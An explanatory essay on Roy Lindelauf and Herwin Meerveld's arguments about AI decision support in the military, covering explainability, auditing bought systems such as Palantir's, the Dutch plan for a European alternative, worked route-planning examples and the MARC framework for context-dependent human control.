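# Roy Lindelauf on trust, explainability and human judgment in military AI decision support

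## Who Roy Lindelauf is and where he wants AI in military decisions

Roy Lindelauf is a Dutch professor of data science and a former military pilot who studies how armed forces can use artificial intelligence (AI) in their decisions. He leads the Data Science Centre of Excellence, the Dutch defence ministry's research hub for data science and AI. He and several co-authors argue that armed forces should use AI to support planning and intelligence work, but that people should still make the decisions and understand the software well enough to question it.

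According to his biography at HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, Lindelauf flew Apache attack helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force and took master's degrees in aerospace engineering and applied mathematics at TU Delft. In 2011 he completed a doctorate at Tilburg University, analysing covert networks with game theory and the mathematics of networks. In December 2026, de Cuijper (2026) described him in *Strategische Vragen* as professor of data science and AI at the Netherlands Defence Academy. He also holds a chair in data science, safety and security at Tilburg. He co-founded the Centre of Excellence, whose research, according to the programme of *Defence Tech Day 2026* (2026), ranges from drone swarms and cybersecurity to explainable AI and decision support.

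Lindelauf developed much of his case with Herwin Meerveld, a lieutenant colonel who coordinates the centre (DSCE). Meerveld has a master's degree in war studies and is a doctoral candidate at Tilburg University, where he works on data science for strategic military decisions.

In a magazine article for the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2022), Lindelauf sketched what AI decision support might look like. NATO has a mission in an invented country X, where terrorist groups threaten a port. An algorithm analyses ten years of data on 770 social, political and economic variables and produces rules. Under one rule, an attack is very likely if the group has lost no more than four leaders and gets money from abroad. Under another, an attack within three months is unlikely if the group is divided. A human expert uses the rules to set policy, which includes patrols where the model predicts trouble and a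 deepfake video that sets the group's leaders against each other. Other algorithms pick out two suspicious ships and score a network of 70,000 people and businesses at the port to produce a list of a hundred suspects. Special forces make arrests and find explosives. Lindelauf said that universities already had the models for all of this, but he questioned whether anyone could use them "without any caveats". He did not say how many of the hundred suspects were innocent, or what an analyst would need to see before acting on a score.

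### Terms

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person makes the decision. For example, a program might rank landing sites and the mission commander picks one. Whether the commander really decides depends on meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and authority to direct a system and answer for its effects. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target and no right to delay lacks meaningful human control.

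A black box is a system whose users can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the reasoning in between, because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. An army that buys a threat-scoring program from a firm that will not disclose its method has bought a black box. Explainability is the degree to which a given person can learn why a system produced a given output, so it varies with the user. An intelligence analyst may learn a good deal from a list of the radar tracks behind a threat score, while a pilot in flight may learn almost nothing from it.

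Even a system that its users understand can fail because of data shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Software that learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs may miss them under snow. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and doubting it when it is likely to be wrong, so a crew would rely on that software in July and double-check it in January. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily and overlook evidence against it, as when the crew believes the label "enemy tank" despite having just heard over the radio that a friendly column is on that road. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, as when planners reject a sound route because a program proposed it.

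### The charge of irresponsibility

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues argue for using AI throughout the long chain of staff work that leads up to a strike, where they think it could help. In their view, the ethical debate on military AI focuses too narrowly on lethal autonomous weapons and on the strike itself, the last moment of an operation. They do not defend those weapons, and they report a general view that such weapons are illegal and immoral.

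As their model of the chain they take the military decision-making process (MDMP), the US Army's seven planning steps. For a brigade with orders to stop an armoured column, the steps would run roughly like this:

1. Receipt of mission: the order arrives and the staff starts to plan.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out the task, the enemy, the terrain and the time available.
3. Course of action development: it drafts several plans, say an ambush at a bridge and a helicopter attack in a valley.
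4. Course of action analysis: it plays each plan through against the enemy's likely reactions, often in a wargame.
5. Course of action comparison: it weighs the plans against one another.
6. Course of action approval: the commander chooses.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition: the staff writes the orders, sends them out and hands over to the units that will act on them.

Each step, Meerveld and colleagues write, "lends itself to automation", but their examples cover the steps unevenly. AI can analyse terrain, summarise reports, help players in a wargame see the adversary's point of view, and show a plan in three dimensions so that the staff can check lines of sight. None of the examples belongs specifically to approval, the step at which the commander commits the force. Several come from targeting, where AI can find the vulnerable parts of an enemy's system, choose a weapon,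 and estimate the harm to civilians. The debate about decision support is therefore still partly about killing, because a program that underestimates civilian harm can do great damage even when a human fires the weapon.

Meerveld and colleagues argue that planners need help because much of their work is slow, manual and based on more information than people can absorb. Planners are also prone to anchoring, the pull of the first information a person receives, and groupthink, in which a team drifts into agreement without testing it. More data and time pressure both make such errors more likely. Software can process more of the data and set out competing hypotheses, so that analysts do not just collect support for the one they favour. It also saves time, which matters because each side tries to observe, decide and act faster than the other. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that ignoring what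 AI could do about these limits, and so perhaps raising the risks to soldiers and civilians, "would be irresponsible and unethical".

The benefits are in some tension. If time pressure contributes to bias, a staff that uses its new speed to act sooner rather than think longer will soon face the same pressure and bias again.

### Helicopters in four quadrants

Meerveld and colleagues draw a square with four quadrants: human strength, human weakness, machine strength and machine weakness. They argue that most writers on military AI discuss only machine weakness, and that a fair debate would cover all four. They use the choice of battle positions for helicopters only as an example of human weakness, but it could easily be extended to the other three quadrants.

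Human planners are prone to anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first information they receive. Aviators who are given an initial list of good positions, for example, may discuss only those and never consider a better ridge two valleys away. A terrain analysis program can compute cover and lines of sight for every ridge on the map, regardless of which one the crew heard about first. Meerveld and colleagues add that such analysis can improve both the commander's own plans and the estimate of what the enemy will most likely do.

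They concede that AI cannot be free of bias, because any machine-learning system needs assumptions to make predictions about cases it has not seen, and its data come from past human decisions. A program that learned from the positions earlier crews chose may also have learned their anchors. They see some benefit in uncovering such a bias, because it teaches a force something about its own past performance. They also hold that people outperform machines at highly complex tasks. A pilot may know that fog fills a certain valley at dawn, or that flying over a certain village would defeat the purpose of the mission, and the map data may contain neither fact.

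In the helicopter case, a crew can also anchor on the program's ranking, just as it would on a colleague's initial list, and automation bias may strengthen the effect. Meerveld and colleagues want people and machines to work as teams. They want leaders to know how developers designed a system, what its outputs are based on, which tasks suit automation and how to deal with technical errors. But they do not address this anchoring problem or discuss automation bias, so they give no reason to expect that a well-informed leader will resist a bad ranking.

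Research on the example continues in a doctoral project that Tilburg University runs with the defence ministry. Thomas Quadt is trying to improve route planning for the Defence Helicopter Command with interactive multi-objective optimisation, in which the planner adjusts the trade-off between competing goals while the algorithm searches.

### Evidence that decisions improve

A force that refuses a tool acts irresponsibly only if its staff would decide better with the tool than without it, after counting the new errors the tool brings. Meerveld and colleagues list possible uses and give reasons to hope for a benefit from each, but they do not measure a net gain. They come closest with digital twins, software copies of equipment that help maintenance crews predict engine failures. They write that digital twins have already shown their value in a military context. However, maintenance is very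 different from choosing a plan of attack.

Researchers who do test planning software may not measure whether it improves decisions. In a study that NC State describes, an algorithm for US Army helicopter transport was tested in numerical experiments with simplified aircraft. It found near-optimal schedules in close to real time for up to 100 requests and a fleet of ten helicopter teams. This is good evidence about the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether a planning staff would decide better with it. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ties the benefits of AI to careful attention to scope, data quality and how people and machines interact. Meerveld seems to accept some condition of this kind too, since the programme of the first DSCE conference lists him as a leader of a session on when data-driven models add value to a decision and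 when they hinder it.

A year later, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2024) developed the complaint about a one-sided debate in *Data Science in Military Decision-Making*, which surveyed 158 peer-reviewed articles from 46 journals. In formal science journals, which cover fields such as mathematics and computing, 92 per cent of the articles focused on opportunities, while in social science journals 59 per cent focused on risks. Few of the 77 articles on military operations dealt with the operational level, where commanders plan campaigns. Articles on opportunities mostly covered battlefield tactics, and those on risks mostly covered strategy. Meerveld and Lindelauf concluded that the people who build models rarely hear about the concerns, and that policymakers who rely on social science get too negative a picture.

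They assumed what policymakers read and did not check it. The 92 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an article that presents a new algorithm counts almost automatically as one about opportunities. They left out conference papers, which make up much of what computer scientists publish, and they had to judge the focus of most articles themselves. In the 2023 paper they had cited an earlier version of the review as saying that most studies of the subject come from social science, but in the published count, which includes articles on non-military subjects, the share is 47 per cent.

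Their sample contained no quantitative study that had a military subject and focused on risks. If those risks haven't been measured, they can't be weighed against the benefits. Yet Meerveld and Lindelauf write that strategic decision-makers have a "moral obligation" to use data science when it can reduce the chance of a strategic failure. The obligation applies only if data science can do this, and they presume that it improves decisions, citing earlier work.

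Lindelauf has since published a worked example that resembles the invented country X. In *Machine learning in militaire besluitvorming*, Mostert, Provoost and Lindelauf (2026) modelled the attacks of JNIM, a jihadist coalition in Africa's Sahel region. They want such a model to be accurate, to make sense to domain experts and to help prevent what it predicts. Their table records yes-or-no variables for each of the 144 months from 2011 to 2022. Algorithms search it for rules of the form "if condition C holds in month m, action A will follow δ months later with a certain probability".

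The article appeared in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator in June 2026. One of its rules concerns attacks like the one that killed 28 soldiers from Benin in January 2025. When a government has received international military support and its security forces have committed no sexual violence against the population, such attacks occur six months later 66 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent otherwise. The rule is a weaker warning than it sounds, because such attacks occur in about half of all months anyway. Its lift is 1.29, which means that 66 per cent is only 1.29 times the ordinary rate (0.66 / 1.29 ≈ 0.51). Its support, the share of months in which the conditions and the attack both occur, is 0.47. The conditions therefore hold about 71 per cent of the time (0.47 / 0.66), and a commander who followed the rule would be on alert in seven months out of ten. A rule about attacks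 on public transport has a much higher lift, 4.84, but its support of 0.07 amounts to about ten months of data.

Mostert and colleagues stress that the rules show correlation, not causation. But they also want a model that helps prevent attacks, which requires some idea of causes. Few officers would conclude from the rule about military support that a government should refuse that support. In Lindelauf's 2022 scenario, though, the expert treats a rule that links division to fewer attacks as a reason to cause division with a deepfake.

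The three checked their rules against incidents from 2023. They give no hit rate for that check in the article, and they do not compare officers' decisions with and without the model. They conclude that the model shows potential, which is much less than the 2023 paper's argument requires.

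## Building or buying a system that can be inspected

An armed force that wants a model like the one for JNIM can build it with its own researchers or buy it from a firm. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025), an article for the US national security outlet War on the Rocks, Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that a force needs to know what goes on inside the systems it buys, and needs its own experts to find out. The article opens with technology executives who tell large audiences that only the newest technology can win the next war, and who present their own products as the answer. Lindelauf and Meerveld see a gap between what firms advertise for systems such as Palantir's Gotham, Avalor's Nexus and Helsing's Altra and what anyone can achieve in a real operation. In their view, firms mostly sell ideas and prototypes, and complete, mission-ready systems do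 not yet exist.

Their evidence comes from their own research on mission planning and drone swarms, where they keep meeting problems that nobody has fully solved, such as how drones should divide up tasks while an enemy works against them. This gives them good reason to doubt vendors' claims, but they report no test of Gotham, Nexus or Altra. They also run a research centre inside a defence ministry, so they could benefit from their first recommendation, which is that armed forces invest in in-house knowledge of data science.

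A study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI supports part of the complaint. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) found that industry has echoed and amplified governments' talk of urgency. They add that hype can hide what a system can actually do.

According to Lindelauf and Meerveld, firms that could build advanced systems often either skip the work that would make them explainable, or do that work but keep their methods secret for fear of losing their lead over competitors. The customer gets a black box in both cases, but secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A contract can oblige a firm to disclose a secret method that its staff understand, but if a method is too complex, the firm may not understand it either. For example, a neural network that finds tanks in photographs can have millions of parameters, and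 an army could have access to all of them and still not know why the network mistook a barn for a tank.

### Rules that people can read

Some models are simple enough to avoid both problems. One example is the short set of rules about country X in the scenario Lindelauf sketched for the Dutch Ministry of Defence in 2022. An intelligence officer can dispute the rule about dead leaders and foreign money without knowing anything about the algorithm. She can ask who counted the dead leaders, whether the money still arrives, and how many past attacks fit the rule.

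The search that produced the rule is harder to judge. An algorithm can form 296,065 pairs from the scenario's 770 variables. If it tested one rule for each pair, and one in a thousand looked striking by chance, it would find about 300 worthless rules, all as easy to read as the good ones. An inspector therefore needs to know how many rules the algorithm tried and how well the ones it kept performed on later data. Mostert and colleagues tested their JNIM rules on later data, but without a published hit rate, an outsider cannot use the result.

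### A model that assumes smoothness

Choosing a flight path is a different kind of problem, because there are endlessly many paths and a planner can judge only a few. Lindelauf and Meerveld describe one method for such cases, Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a good option by informed trial and error. For helicopter routes it might go like this:

1. A planner rates a few routes.
2. A statistical model predicts the rating of every other route and attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction.
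3. The program picks the next route to try, favouring routes with a high predicted rating or a wide margin.
4. The planner rates that route, the model updates its predictions, and the loop starts again.

The model in step 2 is often a Gaussian process, which works on the assumption that a small change in the route makes a small change in its rating. Lindelauf and Meerveld warn that this assumption may not hold in military operations, where conditions can change abruptly and data are noisy or incomplete.

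The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose routes lie side by side across a corridor, from position 0 at the western edge to position 1 at the eastern edge. A planner gives the route at position 0.2 a rating of 4 out of 10 and the route at 0.6 a rating of 8, with no random error in either rating. Before any ratings come in, the model predicts a rating of 6 for every route, with a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 2.

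A formula called the squared-exponential kernel determines how strongly the ratings of two routes are correlated. For routes a distance d apart, the correlation is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length that the designer chooses. If ℓ is 0.2, the ratings of routes 0.2 apart have a correlation of 0.607, and those of routes 0.4 apart have a correlation of 0.135.

Position 0.4 lies halfway between the two rated routes, so both ratings get the same weight, 0.607 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.53. The prediction there is 6 + 0.53 × (4 − 6) + 0.53 × (8 − 6) = 6. The variance (the standard deviation squared) falls from 4 to 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.607² / 1.135) ≈ 1.4, so the standard deviation is about 1.2.

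Suppose an enemy radar covers position 0.4 and the true rating there is 1. The prediction is 5 points too high, an error of more than four standard deviations. The model assigned a probability of about 1 in 80,000 to a rating that low.

Further trials may not correct the mistake. One common way to pick the next route is to add the standard deviation to the prediction and take the highest total. The total is about 7.2 at position 0.4 and 9.0 at position 0.8, so the program would select a route near 0.8 for the planner to assess, leaving the radar undiscovered. If fog closed every route east of 0.4 before the radar was discovered, the program would recommend position 0.4, because it has the highest prediction of the routes still open.

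An inspector who saw only the 6 on the screen could not catch this. She would need:

- the ratings behind the prediction, which would show her that nobody had rated a route between 0.2 and 0.6
- the kernel and its length, with permission to change them (at a length of 0.05 the prediction stays at 6 but the standard deviation goes back up to 2.0, which means that the two ratings tell the planner almost nothing about position 0.4)
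- the list of inputs, because a model whose only input is position cannot take account of a radar, whatever its kernel
- permission to run the program on routes of her own choice, especially past known radars, and to compare the results with the ratings of experienced crews.

A firm could hand over all of this, so a contract could require it to. With a model this small, secrecy is the only obstacle to inspecting it. If the model had dozens of inputs instead of one, complexity would be an obstacle too, because the inspector could no longer find the gaps by eye.

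### Real helicopter routes

Lindelauf had already worked on a planning method that deals with radar directly. He, Herman Monsuur and Mark Voskuijl describe it in a chapter of *Towards a Data-Driven Military* (2023), edited by Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres. They report that crews still plan most offensive missions by hand. Aviators pick battle positions, load masters calculate weight and balance with simple tools, and planners choose routes by looking at maps. This is slow and error-prone, and the plan is hard to change once the mission is under way.

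In their method, the possible waypoints form a network. Each leg from waypoint i to waypoint j has a probability of detection, pᵢⱼ, which planners estimate by simulation from intelligence on radars and missile sites. The program looks for the route with the smallest sum of −ln(1 − pᵢⱼ). The chance of getting through unseen is the product of the chances for each leg, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, which a computer can minimise efficiently. A route with three legs at 10 per cent each leaves a 73 per cent chance of staying unseen (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A route with one leg at 5 per cent and one at 20 per cent leaves 76 per cent (0.95 × 0.8), so the program chooses it even though it contains the most dangerous single leg.

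An officer can inspect this model fairly easily. She can read the probability for each leg, ask where it came from, and remove a radar to see how the route changes. The model can represent sudden jumps in danger, since neighbouring legs can have very different probabilities. However, a missile launcher that nobody has spotted raises none of the probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the legs as independent, although a radar operator who glimpses a helicopter on one leg will watch for it on the next.

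Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl also point out that the enemy can put its radars and missiles where they are most likely to intercept a helicopter, which makes route planning a game between two sides. The same applies to the Gaussian process, where odds of 1 in 80,000 mean little if an opponent has chosen the spot.

Once the program described in the chapter has chosen the waypoints, it needs a model of the helicopter to work out how to fly between them. The air force has detailed flight simulators for pilot training, but their models are typically black boxes from the manufacturer. The three researchers recommend that the air force build its own, simpler models for planning, because the manufacturers' models are hard to fit into an automated planning process. The simplest would treat the helicopter as a single moving point and take its performance from the flight manual. A model made from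 a published manual would also be much easier to check. The researchers expect tests in a simulated environment to show the value of such methods, but the chapter reports no such tests.

### What a contract can open

For systems that a force buys, Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest a compromise in which the firm keeps its system closed to the general market but lets trusted government partners audit it under strict contractual safeguards. They don't set out the terms. The four items on the inspector's list would be a start, and Goussac and Boulanin add more general ones. They want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures. The contract should then specify what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures.

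Updates complicate any audit. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps changing the software after delivery, usually through the cloud. An inspector who approved the March version knows little about its June replacement, so the right to inspect has to cover every update.

A contract clause cannot make a complex model simple. Lindelauf and Meerveld write that even for object detection, a fairly narrow task, explainability depends heavily on the model's design, its training data and the place of use, and often gets worse when the data in use differ from the training data. They propose giving auditors access, but this mainly addresses secrecy. For a complex model, the buyer has to rely on testing. The contract can at least give the army the right to test a tank detector on the army's own photographs, including ones with snow.

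Britain's defence ministry began to organise such testing in November 2025, when, according to Goussac and Boulanin, it launched a pilot called AI Model Arena that compares models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. They caution that tests give only a partial picture of how a machine-learning system may fail. Tests can show that a detector misses a third of tanks in snow, which is a good reason to distrust it in those conditions, but they don't show a commander why it has marked a particular vehicle as hostile.

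An audit also needs people who know what to ask. Lindelauf and Meerveld want AI literacy at every level of the armed forces, meaning enough expertise to judge what a system can do, where it fails and under what conditions a force can use it responsibly. In the route example, full access would not help if nobody in the army thought to ask about the kernel's length. They want firms and universities, in turn, to gain defence literacy, a working knowledge of military operations. An engineer who has never planned a mission might not realise that danger can jump from low to high over a few hundred metres. Soldiers also have to help frame the research questions, such as how a mixed swarm should search an area when its drones have little flying time and the enemy may use countermeasures.

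Lindelauf and Meerveld warn against "overreliance and naive procurement", not against working with industry at all. They do not estimate how many experts a force would need or what those experts would cost. This omission matters because Goussac and Boulanin list a shortage of skilled workers among the problems military buyers already have.

### Haste and delay

Lindelauf and Meerveld also advise armed forces not to let fear of falling behind other states speed up deployment. Two years earlier they had called it irresponsible not to use AI. The two positions are compatible if the duty is to use systems that work, because a force has to find out which ones do. The later article narrows that duty. If complete, mission-ready systems do not exist, it is not irresponsible for a force to decline to buy one, though it may still owe its crews a simpler tool such as the route network.

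The 2023 paper counted speed among the benefits of AI, and a commander who accepts this has a sensible reason to worry about falling behind. Lindelauf and Meerveld do not explain how to tell that worry from the fear they warn against. They also give no test for when a system is good enough to use.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Goussac and Boulanin's main example of a state that could not wait is Ukraine. It was short of tanks and artillery and turned to cheap drones. Because Russian jamming can cut the link between drone and pilot, it uses AI to let some drones carry out part of an attack on their own. Its units can buy directly from a state-run online market with more than 1,000 products. An advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy finds countermeasures, so an army that spent two years on an inspection might approve a tool that no longer worked. Traditional procurement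 is even slower. The F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011.

Goussac and Boulanin write that a buyer can either wait until a system meets existing safety standards or look for new standards that suit AI. They think speed and care can be compatible. Britain, for instance, now prefers to field a minimal version early and improve it in rounds, and a buyer could use each round as a checkpoint. But they found it hard to establish how the states that have sped up procurement apply their own principles of responsible AI. In Ukraine, products on the state-run market reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

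The study, which the Dutch defence ministry helped to fund, does not measure the harm caused by delay. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that it is difficult to judge how much AI has mattered in recent wars because precise information is lacking. The case for haste also depends on the buyer. A year's delay would harm Ukraine every day, while the harm to a country at peace would depend on whether a war comes and how soon.

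### The Dutch two-track policy

The Dutch government is trying to avoid both drawbacks by using an American system while it develops a European one. State Secretary for Defence D.G. Boswijk explained this "two-track policy" to parliament in a letter dated 29 June 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). He had promised the letter on 2 June, when Jagtenberg, a member of parliament for the party D66, asked about a news report that Palantir could access secret defence data. The ministry's internal note on the letter, *Tweesporenbeleid 'AI-Decision Support Systems'*, records the exchange.

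On the first track, the ministry wants to have the basis of a European decision-support system working by mid-2028. It is still defining the technical building blocks and studying European alternatives, and its officials are discussing a joint development plan with Germany, France, Britain and Norway. Boswijk lists legal sovereignty, open standards and data sovereignty among the main principles. On the second track, the forces keep using Palantir's software until the European system can replace it. Boswijk writes that the software gives them a substantial operational advantage, but gives no figures. Van der Burg (2026), in *Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir*, adds that the forces need to work smoothly with NATO allies in the meantime.

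Three safeguards apply during this period. Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and a security clearance may access the network. All data stay under Dutch control in a private cloud in the Netherlands. Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and can see only metadata, such as catalogue information and usage statistics.

Several members of parliament want a firmer end date. In July, Dassen proposed that within two years the government stop all use of Palantir, including the Maven Smart System, which links the weapon systems of different NATO countries (*Motie van het lid Dassen*, 2026). In October, Jagtenberg asked for a concrete timeline for having an alternative available within two years (*Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn*, 2026). The ministry has kept to its target of mid-2028 but has set no date for ending its relationship with Palantir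 altogether, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (2026).

Dassen has since asked whether the ministry has long been running a pilot with the aim of buying Maven (*Het FTM-artikel 'Palantir heeft ‘gevaarlijke’ grip op cruciale Europese infrastructuur'*, 2026). The government postponed its answer on 17 November.

A replacement may be hard to find by 2028. Some government and military officials think Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. France and Germany have pledged to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from the French system Arcadia (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir's military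 AI software*).

Boswijk's letter does not mention Lindelauf or Meerveld, and his priorities differ from theirs. The three safeguards limit what Palantir can see of the Dutch forces but do not let Dutch inspectors see how Palantir's software works, and Boswijk writes nothing about explainability or audits. Lindelauf and Meerveld also warn against lock-in, where a customer can no longer leave its supplier, but they consider inflated expectations and weak scrutiny more urgent. Moving to a European supplier would reduce dependence on the United States but solve neither of those problems, because a European firm can keep its methods just as secret and a European neural network is no easier to interpret. Goussac and Boulanin advise buyers to write their demands into the requirements before inviting bids, since adding them later is harder. The ministry is still at an early enough stage to do that.

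## Deciding what must be explained, and to whom, in each kind of operation

The Dutch ministry can still include explainability in the requirements for its European system, but it would have to specify what needs explaining and to whom. Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) address this problem in *Context is Everything*, a policy note on NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which include lawfulness, accountability, explainability and bias reduction. They argue that what each principle requires depends on the operation.

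### A mine and a satellite

Meerveld and Lindelauf's main example is transparency. When an underwater vehicle detects a possible mine, its software can only estimate what the object is, because currents, salinity and the noise of ships and marine life disturb its data. The vehicle often has to react at once, with little help from an operator, and a mistake can kill people. Meerveld and Lindelauf conclude that such a vehicle needs confidence levels and fail-safes, such as a rule to keep its distance from objects it cannot classify.

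When a satellite is on course to hit a piece of debris, by contrast, its operators usually have hours or days to respond. The satellite's orbit follows well-understood physics, although the debris is harder to track. The operators can trace the calculation step by step and audit it before and after the manoeuvre. A collision would create more debris and endanger other countries' satellites, so the explanation also has to satisfy outsiders.

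Even a confidence level means little without its context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 90 per cent of mines and 5 per cent of harmless objects. In a peacetime harbour where one object in a hundred is a mine, only 15 per cent of the flagged objects are mines (0.009 / 0.0585). In a wartime strait where one object in five is a mine, the share is 82 per cent (0.18 / 0.22). A crew that knew only the 90 per cent figure would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged object in the harbour was a mine.

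### Seventy-five contexts

Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues turned the idea into a grid, the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework. They set it out in *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025), an article in the journal Ethics and Information Technology. The problem they want to solve is "normative uncertainty": developers and soldiers know the general principles but not what responsible use means in a specific operation. The grid has three dimensions:

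- **Domain:** land, sea, air, space or cyberspace.
- **Activity:** offensive kinetic, offensive non-kinetic, defensive kinetic, defensive non-kinetic, or service and support. Kinetic activities use physical force, while non-kinetic ones include jamming and hacking.
- **Phase of conflict:** peace, the grey zone (hostile acts below the threshold of war) or high-intensity warfare.

The framework combines five domains, five activities and three phases into 75 contexts. Shooting down a missile over a city at war, for example, belongs to the air domain, the defensive kinetic activity and the high-intensity warfare phase. People have to work out the requirements for each context themselves, because the framework does not attach rules to them. The policy note recommends a procedure for doing so.

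### A swarm over a city

Meerveld and Lindelauf discuss drone swarms that gather information in cities, but they do not apply their procedure to such a swarm. The following example uses their steps with invented details. A brigade wants to drive ambulances through a contested city and sends twelve small drones ahead to look for roadside bombs and armed men.

The procedure starts by analysing the case to place the mission in the grid. The swarm belongs to air, service and support, and high-intensity warfare. If artillery will also fire at what the drones find, the mission extends into offensive kinetic activity. The brigade should then consider both contexts, because a wrong label could now lead to a death rather than a delayed ambulance.

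Next, Meerveld and Lindelauf recommend a dialogue between operators, planners, technologists, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers. It would follow guidance ethics, a method by Peter-Paul Verbeek and D. Tijink in which the people a technology affects discuss its consequences and agree on actions. These groups often know little about one another's work. According to *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, legal and political experts may not know how the technology works, while engineers may not know the law of war or how soldiers will use the system.

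The policy note does not set out what each participant needs to know. For the swarm, the list might look like this:

| Person | Question | Explanation needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is that a bomb or a rubbish bag? | The image, a confidence level, and a warning if the drone's position is doubtful | Seconds |
| Commander | Can the ambulances use this street? | A map of what the swarm has seen, how long ago, and where it has not looked | Minutes |
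| Lawyer | Was there good reason to think the men on the roof were fighters? | The images and labels the commander saw, and the error rates in similar cities | Hours before a strike, months in an inquiry |
| Engineer | Why did the software take a crutch for a rifle? | Sensor logs, the software version and the training data | Days |

These needs can conflict. The lawyer wants the drones to keep every image, the engineer points out that the drones lack the bandwidth to send them all, and an ethicist objects to storing the faces of thousands of residents. The group might agree that the swarm will keep only the images on which each warning was based, and that the brigade will delete them after a year unless investigators need them for an inquiry.

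The participants then record their possible courses of action, and the reasons for them, in an online MARC repository so that the next brigade does not have to start from nothing. Meerveld and Lindelauf do not reproduce any entries.

The last step is to revise the requirements as failures come to light. Meerveld and Lindelauf propose a database of military AI incidents, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity, that separates minor sensor errors from grave failures such as a misfire by an autonomous weapon. They warn that an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation and that tall buildings can block it. If a falsified signal made the swarm report a bomb two streets from its true position, the brigade would file the incident, and the group would add a requirement that the screen show a warning when satellite navigation disagrees with the drone's motion sensors.

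*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* similarly argues that the first accidents may be unavoidable, but that reporting and analysing them can make repeats much rarer. This depends on armed forces reporting failures that they have strong reasons to keep secret. Meerveld and Lindelauf want mandatory reporting like that in the European Union's AI Act, but the act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so governments would have to create a reporting duty for these systems separately.

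### Three standards of human control

In the policy note, the degree of human control also varies with the context. In high-intensity combat, Meerveld and Lindelauf write, ethical and legal standards demand "full human control over weapon systems". For autonomous cyber agents, programs that detect and answer network attacks on their own, they accept that people often cannot oversee every action. People should instead make sure the agent's design keeps its behaviour predictable, explainable and traceable. For swarms they want flexible, adaptive autonomy, in which the drones might do more when the operator is busy and less when the operator has time.

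Full control is a stricter standard than the United States has adopted. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* presents this phrase alongside similar wording from other states and from international meetings. Practice also falls short of full control. Loitering munitions circle until they find a target, and Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukraine uses some that release force without human approval in the final stage.

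This also applies to older weapons. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that forces have for decades used autonomous defences that pick out incoming missiles mainly by speed and heading. Meerveld and Lindelauf do not say whether switching on a defensive gun of this kind gives a ship's crew full control of it.

They use the term "meaningful human control" only for swarms and do not claim that their standard for cyber agents amounts to it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists the basic requirements on which the debate about autonomous weapons has converged. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, the user must have accurate information, a person must be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. A cyber agent that protects a power grid could meet most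 of these requirements, but timely intervention is difficult because the agent may act within milliseconds. As *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues, adding a human supervisor does not guarantee effective control if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

Meaningful human control of the agent therefore depends on what it may do alone. If it may only disconnect office computers, a technician can undo a mistake within minutes, and the people who set that limit are still in control. If it may also disconnect a substation that supplies a hospital, patients could die before anyone can step in. Requiring human approval for substations would restore control but slow the defence. Meerveld and Lindelauf want such an agent to avoid accidental harm to civilian services, but they do not say which actions should need approval.

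Their standards also overlap. A program that attacks an enemy's power grid during a war is both a weapon and a cyber agent, and they do not say which standard should apply.

Adaptive autonomy for swarms is the least developed of these ideas, and Meerveld and Lindelauf call it underexplored. An operator will probably hand the most work to the drones at the busiest moments, when their mistakes would be hardest to notice.

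### How much explanation is enough

The brigade can use MARC to identify which context it is in, but not to determine how much explanation is enough there. The one-year limit on storing images came from an invented discussion, and another group in the same context might have chosen a week. Meerveld and Lindelauf set no minimum that every group must meet and give no method for settling disputes, such as one between the lawyer and the operator.

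The grid of contexts has no dimension for some of the facts that matter most, such as how noisy the data are, how much time people have and who suffers from an error. The contrast between the mine and the satellite depends on these facts, but they can differ widely within one context. A crew clearing mines for a convoy that sails next week and a crew with a torpedo heading for its ship are both classed as sea, defensive kinetic and high-intensity warfare, but the first has days to study an explanation and the second has seconds. A group that relied only on the label could give both crews the same screen.

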